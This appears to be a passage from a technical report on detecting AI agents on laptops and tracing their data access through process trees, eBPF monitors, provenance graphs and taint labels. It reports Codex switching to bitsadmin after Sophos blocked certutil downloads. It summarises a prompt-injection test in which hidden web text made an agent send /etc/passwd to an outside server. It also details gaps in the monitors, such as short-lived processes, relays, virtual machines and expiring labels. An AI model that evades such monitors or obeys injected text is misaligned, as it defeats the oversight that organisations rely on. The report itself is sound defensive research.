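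| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any process with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed the agent with a local model and the one that controlled a browser without a shell. The file-name detector was bound to fail because none of the synthetic agents was a known product.

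Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliably it finds agents. It found two of the agents, one that contacted OpenAI and one that connected intermittently, in only three of five runs. In the administrator runs, it found 11 of the 12 agents and missed the intermittent one every time. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on this same set. One version mistook the `git` loop for an agent, and the next missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks. Because there are so few cases, the statistical ranges for the detectors overlap, and Canale and Soulis say the test cannot rank them. The test does clearly show which kinds of program each method gets wrong.

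The researchers also compared Agent Detector's findings with the real AI software on the laptop. It gave the expected result for all nine tools checked, including three that had left only traces after removal. When run as an administrator, however, it also reported two background services as active, one for Cowork's virtual machine and one for Codex. Windows runs both whether or not anyone uses the applications, so an active finding does not prove that a person was working with an agent.

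### What a periodic scan misses

In the main test, each scan took place within seconds of an agent starting, which would rarely happen with hourly scans. When Canale and Soulis ran one agent for five seconds and scanned after it had exited, Agent Detector missed it. Windows' history, which only an administrator could read, recorded that Python had run, but that alone doesn't show that an agent ran, because Python runs for many reasons.

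One test of Agent Detector used an intermittent agent that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector scanned 40 times at random intervals and found the agent in 15 scans, or 38%, close to the share of scans in which the agent had a connection open. This agent used Anthropic's API, whose addresses are easy to recognise. An agent with the same pattern but a provider on a content-delivery network would be harder to detect, because the scan would also have to coincide with one of the agent's brief shell commands.

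Agent Detector can also miss agents that keep a connection open. Canale and Soulis kept 12 connections open to four providers on content-delivery networks and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. After 295 seconds, Agent Detector recognised none of the connections, by which time Windows had deleted the providers' names from its DNS cache. It recognised the connection to OpenAI for less than a minute at best, and in one run not at all. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that had kept the same connection open since the last scan.

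Two other agents went undetected for reasons unrelated to timing. One used a relay whose address was written into its script, so neither the catalogue nor the computer's settings showed that it was contacting a model. The other ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux programs in a virtual machine. Like the code that Cowork runs in its virtual machine, this agent did not appear in the Windows process list.

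Software that records events continuously would deal with some of these cases. For example, it could raise an alert when a process looks up the address of a model service and then starts a shell, even if the process exits a few seconds later. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but did not test it. It would produce far more data than an hourly scan and would still miss agents in virtual machines and unknown relays.

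### Following an action back to an agent

Once an organisation knows which process is the agent, it can use the process tree to attribute some actions to that agent. If Claude Code started a shell and the shell started a script, the script's file accesses are part of Claude Code's work.

This chain breaks easily, as Canale and Soulis discovered by accident. They were using an AI coding agent to run their tests, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed one of the test's MCP servers to it. The attribution was correct, since the coding agent was an ancestor of the server, but it spoiled the experiment. They then started each test program through a launcher that exited immediately, which left the program with no living ancestor. A real agent can also break the chain if its script starts a background program and then exits, or schedules a task for later. EDR software that records every process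 as it starts can often reconstruct the chain, but a scan of running processes cannot.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the endpoint security company Sophos, examines processes that coding agents started on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026, and which of the company's detection rules they triggered. Sophos measured the results by the number of distinct machines. Rules against access to stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which Sophos blocked an action, and rules against suspicious ways of running code for 28.8%. Among rules that only record activity, the largest groups were evasion of security software, at 38.5%, and communication with an attacker's server, at 34.0%.

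Sophos didn't publish the number of machines behind these shares, so we can't tell from them how often coding agents trigger its rules. It says the change in its data is "not large yet".

In one case, Claude Code used a browser-control add-on that decrypted the browser's stored data through PowerShell, a Windows shell. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but blocked it under a rule meant to stop that kind of access. That rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential blocks. In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official website with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After Sophos had blocked several attempts over ten minutes, Codex switched to another tool, `bitsadmin`, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a failure used to be a good sign of a human attacker.

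Sophos has narrowed one old rule because agents write PowerShell commands in a format that attackers used as a disguise. It intends other rules to keep blocking agents because it considers some actions risky whoever performs them. This seems right, because the process tree shows which agent acted but not why. An agent following a hidden instruction to collect passwords could leave the same chain of processes as one repairing a browser login for its user. In one example, Sophos found Claude running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so the user had probably not approved the individual commands.

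### A separate account for the agent

An organisation could give each agent its own operating-system account instead of reconstructing process trees. When a program opened the salary spreadsheet, the record would then show whether it ran under the agent's account or the analyst's, even if the agent's script had started that program in the background and exited.

Microsoft announced accounts of this kind in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in ordinary applications. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent and the applications it operates run under the agent's account. Including the applications matters because when an agent opens a file by clicking on a word processor's menus, the word processor is the process that opens it.

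Windows can run an agent in an agent workspace, a separate session with its own account and desktop, so the user can keep working at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, and the user can always allow this, never allow it, or decide each time. If the user gave the agent access to Documents so it could use a customer's files, it could also open a salary spreadsheet stored there. The separate account would help an investigator show that the agent had opened the spreadsheet, but would not stop the agent from opening it.

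Agent workspace was in private preview in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), and the support page, updated on 5 December, still described it as experimental. Microsoft has since introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can use. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of MXC in June, and the system became generally available on 7 October 2026.

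Only some of these containers provide a separate account. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* explains that session containers, which work only on Windows, have their own account, desktop and clipboard. The lighter process containers confine a program within the user's own environment. On Windows, process containers can record attempts to access files and addresses that aren't permitted, but if the agent had permission to use the analyst's folder, that record would not include the spreadsheet.

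Many popular agents do not use separate accounts. GitHub Copilot CLI adopted process containers, and Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes coding agents of this type as running in the user's session. Windows can tag their processes as agent activity, which could help with attribution even without a separate account. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Codex and GitHub Copilot already support MXC and that Anthropic plans to, so Claude Code and Cowork did not yet use it in early October. An agent that supports MXC may still not have a separate account, since its developer can choose process containers instead. A home-made agent may use neither.

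Companies will get some control over this through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing computers. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune policies for MXC are due "soon", but will cover only process containers, and only for agents that already work with MXC.

A local account also doesn't change how online services identify the agent. If the agent posts the customer summary with the analyst's access token, the shared workspace will probably record the analyst as the author. Microsoft plans to help distinguish agents from people through Entra, its service for company logins, but the October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, listed that feature as still to come.

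## What counts as accessing data, and linking an access to its instruction

Proof that an agent's script opened a salary spreadsheet does not establish whether any salaries reached the model, or which instruction led the agent to run the script. To establish either, an investigator has to combine records from different places, and the links between those records are often guesses.

### Five stages of access

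An alert that an agent accessed a file could mean any of the following:

1. A program opened the file.
2. The program read some or all of its bytes.
3. The agent's software put some of those bytes in the model's context.
4. The software sent them to the model's provider.
5. Something the agent produced, such as a document or an upload, used them.

The files an agent opens can contain far more data than its model receives. Suppose an analyst asks which contracts mention a penalty for late delivery, and the agent runs a text search on a folder of 2,000 files. The search program reads every file but prints only three matching lines, which are all the model receives. A count of opened files would record access to 2,000 documents, although the model received text from at most three of them.

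Data can also leave the laptop without entering the model's context. For example, an agent can write a script that reads a customer list, uploads the whole list to another service and prints "done", which is the only output the model receives.

Anthropic recommends a similar technique in its guidance on using MCP servers through code. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. If the model makes each tool call itself, the transcript passes through its context twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a two-hour meeting. If the model instead writes a script that makes both calls, the transcript never enters its context, which Anthropic considers an advantage for cost and privacy. An investigator could therefore find the full transcript in the model's context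 after one request and none of its text after an identical request.

### Which record shows which stage

The table applies the five stages to the text search and the upload script.

| Stage | Text search | Upload script | Record that can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2,000 files | 1 file | The operating system's file events |
| Read | 2,000 files | 1 file | The operating system's read events |
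| In the model's context | 3 lines | "done" | Tool results in the agent's event stream or the provider's transcript |
| Sent to the provider | 3 lines, if the model is remote | "done", if the model is remote | Logged or decrypted requests to the model |
| Used in an output | Perhaps the 3 lines | The whole file | The output itself, if it contains the data unchanged |

Windows has separate security events for the first two stages. Event 4656 shows that a program requested access to a file and whether Windows granted it, but Microsoft warns that it does not show whether the program used that access. Event 4663 does show this. Despite its title, Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object* describes an event that Windows generates only when a program has used its access right, and never for a failed attempt. Windows creates either event only for files whose audit settings cover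 it, so an organisation has to choose the files or folders in advance.

Linux monitors can make the same distinction. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF monitor that waits for a read call to finish and counts it only if the kernel transferred at least one byte. This excludes refused and failed reads. However, a program can map a file into its memory and use the contents without making read calls, so a monitor that checks only those calls can miss a read.

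Records of the third stage come from the agent's software or the model's provider. When a tool finishes, Claude Code's event stream includes the size of the result in bytes. A result of 300 bytes after a search of 2,000 files would show that very little reached the model, even if the organisation doesn't log the text. To log the text, an administrator has to turn on both content logging and tracing, which is still in beta. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then records up to 60 KB, by default, of each output from shell commands and its own file-reading tool. It omits images, PDFs and any call that ended in an error.

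Another Claude Code setting logs the body of every request to the model, and this log is the most direct local evidence of the fourth stage. With a remote model, the third and fourth stages nearly coincide, and with a model on the laptop there is no fourth stage.

The last stage is the hardest to establish. If the model rephrased or averaged what it read, the influence happened inside the model, which none of these records cover.

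### Two reads that look the same

An organisation has to decide which stage of access it cares about before it can write a rule. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case that forces this choice. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on software that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed methods that should not leave the machine, but the compiler has to read those files to turn the code into a working program.

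At the file level, a read by the agent looks the same as a read by the compiler. Both use the same account, and the compiler runs as a child process of the agent's shell. But the compiler turns what it reads into compiled code on the same machine, while what the agent reads enters the model's context and is sent to the provider.

Roy defines a forbidden read by the third stage, as one that brings bytes from a protected file into the model's context or the transcript. The definition allows an exception for compiler error messages, which may quote a rejected line, because the agent needs them to correct its work. The exception does not cover the compiler's other output modes, some of which print an entire file. Knowing that the compiler opened a protected file is therefore not enough to show that the file stayed out of the context.

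A kernel cannot observe the purpose of a read, so Roy lists what it can observe instead: the process that opened the file, that process's ancestors and the destination of its output.

### From an instruction to system calls

Instructions rarely name the files and programs that an agent will use. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". To carry this out, an agent might open several source files, start a compiler and run tests in Python. The agent's own log may contain the request, while a system-call monitor records the resulting actions. The paper calls the distance between the request and these actions the semantic gap.

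*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the files in which 64 popular software projects give standing instructions to coding agents. It identified 1,127 rules that software could in principle check by observing the computer. Only 26.4% of these, such as "Never push to main directly", specified everything needed for the check. The other 73.6% required knowledge of the project or of the current task. For example, checking "Run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing the project's test command. A language model did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. Requests typed in a hurry are probably vaguer than these rules, which were written for reuse.

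After an agent has turned a request into commands, an investigator has to work backward from a system call to look for the instruction behind it.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight is an open-source monitor that tries to link data accesses to their instructions automatically. It uses eBPF on Linux to collect the model's messages and the computer's activity separately, then joins them.

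AgentSight captures the messages by attaching probes to the sending and receiving functions of the encryption library a program uses. A program typically passes readable text to this library, which encrypts it before it goes over the network and decrypts the replies. The probes let AgentSight copy each request before encryption and each reply after decryption, without a proxy or changes to the agent. AgentSight also reassembles streamed replies.

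Other probes record when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to an address. A busy computer produces too many of these events to analyse, so AgentSight filters them inside the kernel and keeps only those from the agent and its descendant processes.

AgentSight then looks for links between a model response and the events that follow it, using three signals:

- **Process tree:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
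- **Time:** the action took place within a short window after the response. Zheng and colleagues set this window at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the details of the system call.

Finally, AgentSight gives the joined record to a second language model in a prompt that instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

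In the customer summary, the model's response would contain the command that runs the script. A shell would start under the agent almost immediately, with the script's name among its arguments, so all three signals would link the shell to that command. The link to the salary spreadsheet would be much weaker. The process tree would still connect the script to the agent, but if the model had named only the script and the folder, there would be no file name to match. If the script spent a second on the contract first, it would also open the spreadsheet after the time window had closed.

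The joined record would cover some stages of access better than others. Zheng and colleagues name one file-related system call, `openat2`, which shows that a program opened a file but not that it read anything. The captured request to the model would show whether the script's output contained salaries. If a file's contents never reached the model, AgentSight might not reveal whether the program had read the file or only opened it.

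### What the tests measured

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each. Reading and describing a software project took 132.33 seconds with AgentSight and 127.98 without it, writing a short program took 23.64 instead of 22.54, and compiling a project took 92.72 instead of 92.40. They report less than 3% overhead, which is true of the average but not of the first two tasks.

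Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, who developed a competing monitor, later measured AgentSight on similar tasks with five runs each.

| Task | Zheng and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a project | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The two teams used different projects, computers and versions of Claude Code, so we shouldn't read much into the differences between their results. Bao and colleagues add that on longer tasks, variation in the network and in the number of model turns has a much larger effect than the monitor. Three to five runs are enough to estimate the monitor's overhead at a few percent, but not much more precisely.

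To test detection, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a project whose README directed it to a web page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a Linux computer's user accounts, and send it to an outside server as a supposedly necessary build step. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated task.

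This shows that the method can work, and 37 events are much easier for a person to review than 521. But it is a single attack, which the researchers set up themselves. Their other two case studies, of an agent stuck repeating a failed search and of six agents working on one project, were not about attacks. The researchers report no error rate for any of the three. Estimating how often AgentSight raises false alarms or misses attacks would require running it on many ordinary tasks and many different attacks. Zheng and colleagues also didn't compare the links AgentSight made with a known list of which response had caused which action, so the accuracy of the joining step is unknown.

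The second model has another weakness that the case study doesn't test. If the joined record includes text from the malicious page, an attacker could address some of that text to the second model.

AgentSight also collects less on many laptops than it did in these tests, which ran on a Linux server. According to the project's current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, live capture with eBPF requires Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, the tool can use the session files that agents save, but that record is not independent of the agent. Even on Linux, AgentSight must find the right functions inside Claude Code, which has its encryption library built in, and it cannot capture the model traffic of the code editor Cursor through eBPF.

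### Why closeness in time is weak evidence

An action that comes shortly after a model response may be unrelated to it. Agents do several things at once, particularly when one agent delegates work to others. Suppose two model responses arrive 200 milliseconds apart, and a process under the agent opens a file 100 milliseconds after the second. If an action can be linked to any response in the preceding 500 milliseconds, this one matches both, and timing alone is not enough to tell which response caused it. The agent's software also opens files for its own purposes, such as saving the conversation, and may do so just after a response.

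A short window also misses real effects. Claude Code may ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and its traces record that wait separately from the command's running time. If the analyst takes a minute to approve the script, it starts long after the window has closed. A build like the one in the compilation test can keep opening files for a minute and a half. A longer window would catch more of these actions, but also more unrelated ones.

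Even a correct link traces an action only to the model response just before it. In the prompt-injection test, a web page that the agent had fetched earlier led the model to produce the command that sent the file away. Timing cannot identify which part of the context caused a response.

The other two signals help, though each has limits. The process tree is much stronger evidence than timing, but it identifies only the agent, not the prompt, and a single process may handle forty prompts in one session.

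Matching text works well for an unusual file name but badly for one like `README.md`, which many programs open. It also assumes that the command the model wrote is the command that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had run on Windows for six developers. Software between the model and the program had changed the meaning of 1,199 commands, or about 2.5%, by dropping quotation marks, merging backslashes or cutting off long text. For example, `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. On Linux, where AgentSight captures live activity, the researchers found no changes in about 167,000 commands that agents had passed to the shell in the usual way.

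Simple text comparison can also make the opposite error, because two different strings may have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues compared commands before and after delivery, this method wrongly classified 15 of 35 unchanged commands as changed.

Zheng and colleagues write that AgentSight's signals together "definitively establish" cause, but they also describe its linking as heuristic, which is more accurate. Bao and colleagues criticise AgentSight for this heuristic linking and argue that each event should include the link from the start, so that nobody has to infer it.

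Agents can supply such a link themselves. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on, Claude Code gives every shell command it runs an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the tool call. An environment variable is a piece of text that a process normally passes on to its children. A program designed to read the variable can attach its own records to the same tool call. Most programs ignore it, but a monitor could in principle read it from each process and connect a script's file accesses to the tool call that started the script. This works only if the agent's maker has built it in, and any program that passes the variable on can remove or change it.

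Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to work without the agent's help. When AgentLoupe recognises a new prompt in the traffic to the model, it gives the prompt a number inside the kernel and attaches that number to the actions of the agent and its child processes. It also attaches the number to files the agent writes, so it can recognise some actions that happen after the agent has exited. The researchers have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a number to the wrong action or fails to attach one.

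## Tracing data through files and programs

When an agent uploads a file that contains a salary, an investigator will want to know how the salary got there. It may have passed from a payroll export to a spreadsheet, then to a temporary copy, and then into a summary the agent wrote. The record of this path is the data's lineage, which researchers also call provenance.

### What a lineage record contains

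*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes lineage as a graph that connects data, the activities that used or changed it, and the people or organisations responsible. On a computer, the data are mostly files and network messages, and the activities are processes. In the graph for the customer summary, arrows would run from the price list, the contract and the salary spreadsheet to the agent's script, and from the script to its temporary copy of the text. Others would run from the agent to the finished summary and to the connection it used for posting.

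The researchers' own system, CamFlow, also creates a new version of a file or process each time information flows into it. If a colleague corrected the spreadsheet, the graph would show whether the script had read it before or after.

An activity log records many of the same events as a lineage graph but doesn't connect them. It might show that a script read a spreadsheet at 10:42 and wrote a file at 10:43, but an investigator would have to decide whether the two events were related. A lineage graph links them because the script could have put data from the spreadsheet into the file. A byte-exact trace would show which characters in the file, if any, came from which cells of the spreadsheet.

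System calls don't provide enough information to trace data byte by byte, because the kernel handles a program's reads and writes but not the calculations between them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for AI agents, therefore makes a cautious assumption. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as containing data from `a.txt`, even if the script wrote something unrelated. An arrow in a data-flow graph built this way means only that data may have flowed in that direction.

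Some uncertainty would remain even if we knew exactly what a program does. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) showed, for database queries, that no general method can decide whether a correct record of dependencies is as small as possible. Practical methods therefore include some links that may be unnecessary.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) suggests labeling each link between steps in an agent's history by the evidence for it. A link is observed if the agent's log shows the access, declared if extra logging reported it, and inferred if it depends on an assumption, such as that each step used every earlier step. Even an observed link shows only that two steps used the same file or record. The later step may not have relied on the earlier one.

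Investigators can follow the arrows backward to find where data came from, or forward to find where it went. Pasquier and colleagues point out that these uses need different records, since tracing a file's origin requires every flow into it and tracing its spread requires every flow out of it. Records used to trace origins also have to start early. If a coworker saved the payroll export in the customer's folder last year and monitoring began this morning, the graph would begin with a spreadsheet of unknown origin.

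### Fifty years of tracking information

The basic method is older than AI agents. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns a security class to each file or variable, and optionally to each process. If a program calculates a result from data in classes A and B, the result belongs to a combined class, A ⊕ B. The program may store the result in an object of class C only if the organisation permits data to flow from the combined class to C, written A ⊕ B → C.

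In one of Denning's examples, the classes are sets of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. The ⊕ operation merges the sets, so a report based on medical and financial records has both properties and may flow only into files that have both. Denning showed that, under a few modest assumptions, the classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a lowest class that both can flow into.

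Denning also described existing systems in which a process's class could only rise. In one, the Privacy Restriction Processor, a process took on the classes of everything it read and passed them to everything it wrote. These systems missed some flows. Suppose a program creates a warning file only if a salary exceeds a limit. If no file appears, anyone who knows how the program works learns that no salary exceeds the limit, although the program wrote nothing that could carry a class. Denning called this an implicit flow.

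The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recent defences for agents as extensions of this model that aim to keep untrusted text from influencing sensitive tool calls.

The kernel of HiStar, an experimental operating system, labels each of its objects with a cautious estimate of the data it might contain. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* gives the example of a virus scanner, which has to read private files and could leak them if an attacker took control of it. On HiStar, the scanner must take on the files' label before it can read them, and it then loses access to the network. A separate 110-line program is allowed to remove the label and reports the scan's result to the user. The user's privacy then depends on those 110 lines rather than the scanner's 40,000, but this protection requires adopting a new operating system.

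*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked data inside running applications on Android phones. Tracking every processor instruction makes a program run 2 to 20 times slower, so TaintDroid followed the variables in each application's code, with coarser tracking for files and for messages between applications. This slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%, although a later journal version gives 32%. In a study of 30 popular applications, TaintDroid correctly flagged 105 transmissions of sensitive data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 applications, potential misuse.

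TaintDroid worked because Android applications ran in an interpreter that the researchers could modify, and few applications included their own compiled code. An agent on a laptop may use Python, a shell and several compiled programs for one task, so modifying one interpreter would cover only part of its work. Even on Android, an application could evade TaintDroid through implicit flows.

Whole-system provenance covers every program but doesn't track what happens to data inside each one. CamFlow, one such system, records exchanges between processes, files and connections from the moment Linux starts. In tests by Pasquier and colleagues, it added 2% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel and 11% to a mail server simulation. Its records can grow larger than the data they describe, so users can limit them to chosen files or programs. Pasquier and colleagues warn that this kind of record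 shows every output of a program as depending on everything the program has read so far.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden, the eBPF monitor that Cui and colleagues published in September 2026, applies whole-system tracking to agents. It puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

1. **Start:** when a marked process starts another process, the child inherits the mark.
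2. **Write:** when a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
3. **Read:** when a process reads from a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. **Exit:** when a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

Cui and colleagues express the rules in Boolean algebra. Let τ be 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one. For an event that leads from a source s to a destination d, the new value is

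τ(d) = τ(d) OR τ(s).

The OR means that no event can turn a 1 back into a 0. Renaming a marked file doesn't remove the mark either, because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same when the name changes.

The deliberately loose exit rule keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, but Cui and colleagues say it does not show that the parent received any data. The rule can also mark the wrong process, because Linux gives a program a substitute parent if its original parent exits first. The substitute may be `systemd`, which starts most background services. Once `systemd` was marked, every service it started later would inherit the mark under the first rule.

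### The rules applied to the customer summary

In the customer summary example, the agent's process has the mark from the start. The script inherits it, and the temporary copy gets it when the script writes the text to disk. If a backup program reads that copy overnight, it gets the mark too, as does every file it writes afterwards.

This mark shows the agent's influence but doesn't distinguish salaries from prices. The spreadsheet stays unmarked because the agent only read it. To follow the salaries, a monitor would need a second label that starts at the spreadsheet. Agent-Warden has no such label, but the table shows how one would spread under the same rules.

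| Event | Rule | What gets the salary label |
|---|---|---|
| The script reads the spreadsheet | Read | The script |
| The script saves a temporary copy of the text | Write | The temporary copy |
| The script finishes | Exit | The shell that started it |
| The shell finishes | Exit | The agent |
| The agent saves the summary | Write | The summary |

The exit rule is essential here because the script's printed text normally reaches the agent through a pipe, a direct channel between processes, and Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow pipes. Without the rule, the label would stop at the script and its temporary copy, and the summary would appear unrelated to the salaries.

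The same rule labels the summary whether or not it contains a salary. The table would be identical if the script had read the spreadsheet and printed only the column headings, or nothing.

Agent-Warden could also miss the salaries if the script mapped the spreadsheet into memory instead of making read calls. Its marks disappear when the computer restarts, and may disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its record of a file. Agent-Warden doesn't track network connections, so its graph would end with the saved summary and not show the agent posting it.

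### How Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden

Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports, in one prepared scenario. An agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and a program that had not come from the agent later read it. Langfuse had no record of that program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the monitor on two computers.

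The rules worked consistently in this scenario. Every run repeated the same short chain, so the result gives little indication of how many false links Agent-Warden would draw during a day of ordinary work.

To measure overhead, the researchers repeated a cycle of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On a desktop processor, the two versions slowed the cycle by 0.2% and 1.1%, less than the measurements varied between rounds. On a slower ARM processor, both versions slowed it by 3.5%.

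### How AgentLoupe traces a delayed action

Unlike Agent-Warden's mark, AgentLoupe's label can identify the request behind an action. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives each prompt a number and uses that number as the label. It stores the number with the inode of any file the agent writes, and any process that later opens or runs the file gets the number. When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket, AgentLoupe also attaches the number to the socket, which is the kernel's object for one end of a network connection.

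Suppose the analyst asks the agent to post an updated summary every Monday. The agent writes a script, schedules it on the computer and exits. On Monday, the system's scheduler starts the script. AgentSight's process tree would not link the script to the request because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and its time window would not link them because several days have passed. AgentLoupe can link them because the script and the schedule both still have the number of the analyst's request. The process that runs the script gets the same number, and so does its connection to the shared workspace.

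Bao and colleagues tested a harmful version of this case, in which a scheduled script opened a network connection after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe traced the connection to the request that had produced the script. In a second test, one session saved an instruction in a file, and a later session loaded the file and acted on the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

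Both tests used attacks that the researchers had set up, and neither included ordinary tasks for comparison, so the rates of false and missed links remain unknown. The scheduled case suggests how false links could arise. The scheduler opens the schedule that the agent edited, so AgentLoupe's rules would give the scheduler the number, and unrelated jobs that the scheduler started later could inherit it.

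AgentLoupe also doesn't label the original data, so it could show that the Monday upload began with the analyst's request, but not whether the upload contained anything from the salary spreadsheet.

The researchers measured AgentLoupe's overhead in the same tests they used for AgentSight. They also ran AgentLoupe with label propagation turned off, which shows how much of the overhead comes from the labels.

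| Task | Added time, labels not spreading | Added time, full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a project | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure is within the normal variation between runs. Labels add the most overhead to compilation, which opens many files and spends little time waiting for a model.

ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues that uses labels to enforce rules, had a similar overhead. It slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by at most 8.4%. Most users would probably accept this slowdown, so accuracy is the larger obstacle to tracking labels on a laptop.

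### How 10 true links become 150

Over-labelling, which researchers also call dependency explosion, means marking so many things as influenced that the marks no longer distinguish one case from another. *HADES* (2024) attributes the problem on a single computer to long-running processes, because a tracker treats each input to such a process as a cause of every later output. An agent that an analyst leaves open all day is one such process.

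Suppose an agent reads 30 files and then writes 5. A tracker that follows the coarse rule links every file read to every file written, so it draws 30 × 5 = 150 links. If each output used two of the inputs, only 5 × 2 = 10 of those links, or about 7%, are true. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) explains that, in general, m inputs and n outputs can produce up to m × n links.

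The total number of links depends on the order of reads and writes. If the agent reads six new files before each write, the first output gets 6 links, the second 12, and the fifth 30. The five outputs get 90 links in total, of which 11% are true.

The coarse rule finds all 10 true links, so it is useful for ruling out copying. If the tracker covers every channel the data could have taken and draws no link from the salary spreadsheet to a document, no salary was copied into that document. A link is much weaker evidence, because 14 out of 15 links in this example are false.

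False links also multiply as people and programs reuse the outputs. If a second agent reads all five files and writes a report, the tracker links the report to all 30 originals. After a few weeks, most documents on the laptop could have the salary label, and the label would no longer help anyone find the ones that contain salaries.

People can check only a limited number of links. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers who handle EDR products wanted graphs of about 10 to 100 links. Real graphs can have more than a million links. Even the 150 links from one small task are more than the managers wanted.

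### Starting again with each prompt

AgentLoupe limits over-labelling by giving each independent prompt a new number, so the events in a long session aren't all linked together. The same method would help with the 30 files. Suppose the analyst sent five prompts, and for each prompt the agent read six files and wrote one. A tracker that started afresh with each prompt would draw only 5 × 6 = 30 links. If both true inputs to each output were among the six files read for that prompt, a third of the links would be true.

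But a new prompt doesn't clear the model's context. If the analyst writes "use the labour costs from before", the agent could use salaries it read three prompts earlier without reopening the spreadsheet. The new label would leave out this true link. AgentLoupe reduces the loss by storing a pointer from each new number to the previous one, so an investigator can follow the chain back. In the file example, following every pointer would recover all 90 links.

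ActPlane's labels normally stay on a process until it exits. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, without the inherited labels, when too many have built up. This would also lose true links between the data and the new process if the old process passed some of the data to it, for example in the command that started it.

### Letting labels expire

*Marlin* (2024), a system that searches lineage graphs for attacks, removes labels after a set time or number of steps. With shorter limits, it does less work but can't trace an attack as far back or through as many programs. AgentLoupe also lets users set a time limit.

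A time limit on labels would work against the delayed tracing that AgentLoupe was built for. If labels expired after a day, the scheduled script could not be traced on Monday to a request the analyst made the previous Wednesday. An attacker who knew the limit could wait for the labels to expire. A limit on the number of steps has a similar weakness, since someone could copy a file repeatedly until the label ran out.

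How long a label should last depends on its purpose. A label that shows which prompt led to an action may matter less after a month, but salaries are still confidential then, so a label that marks them should last as long as the data does.

### Tracking smaller units of work

A tracker can also divide a long-running program into smaller units and link each output only to the inputs of the same unit. *ProPatrol* (2018) treats each email a user reads, or each website open in a browser, as a separate unit. It looks for the boundaries between units in system calls, whereas earlier methods needed heavy changes to the program or developer annotations in its source code. A misplaced boundary could separate an output from its real source.

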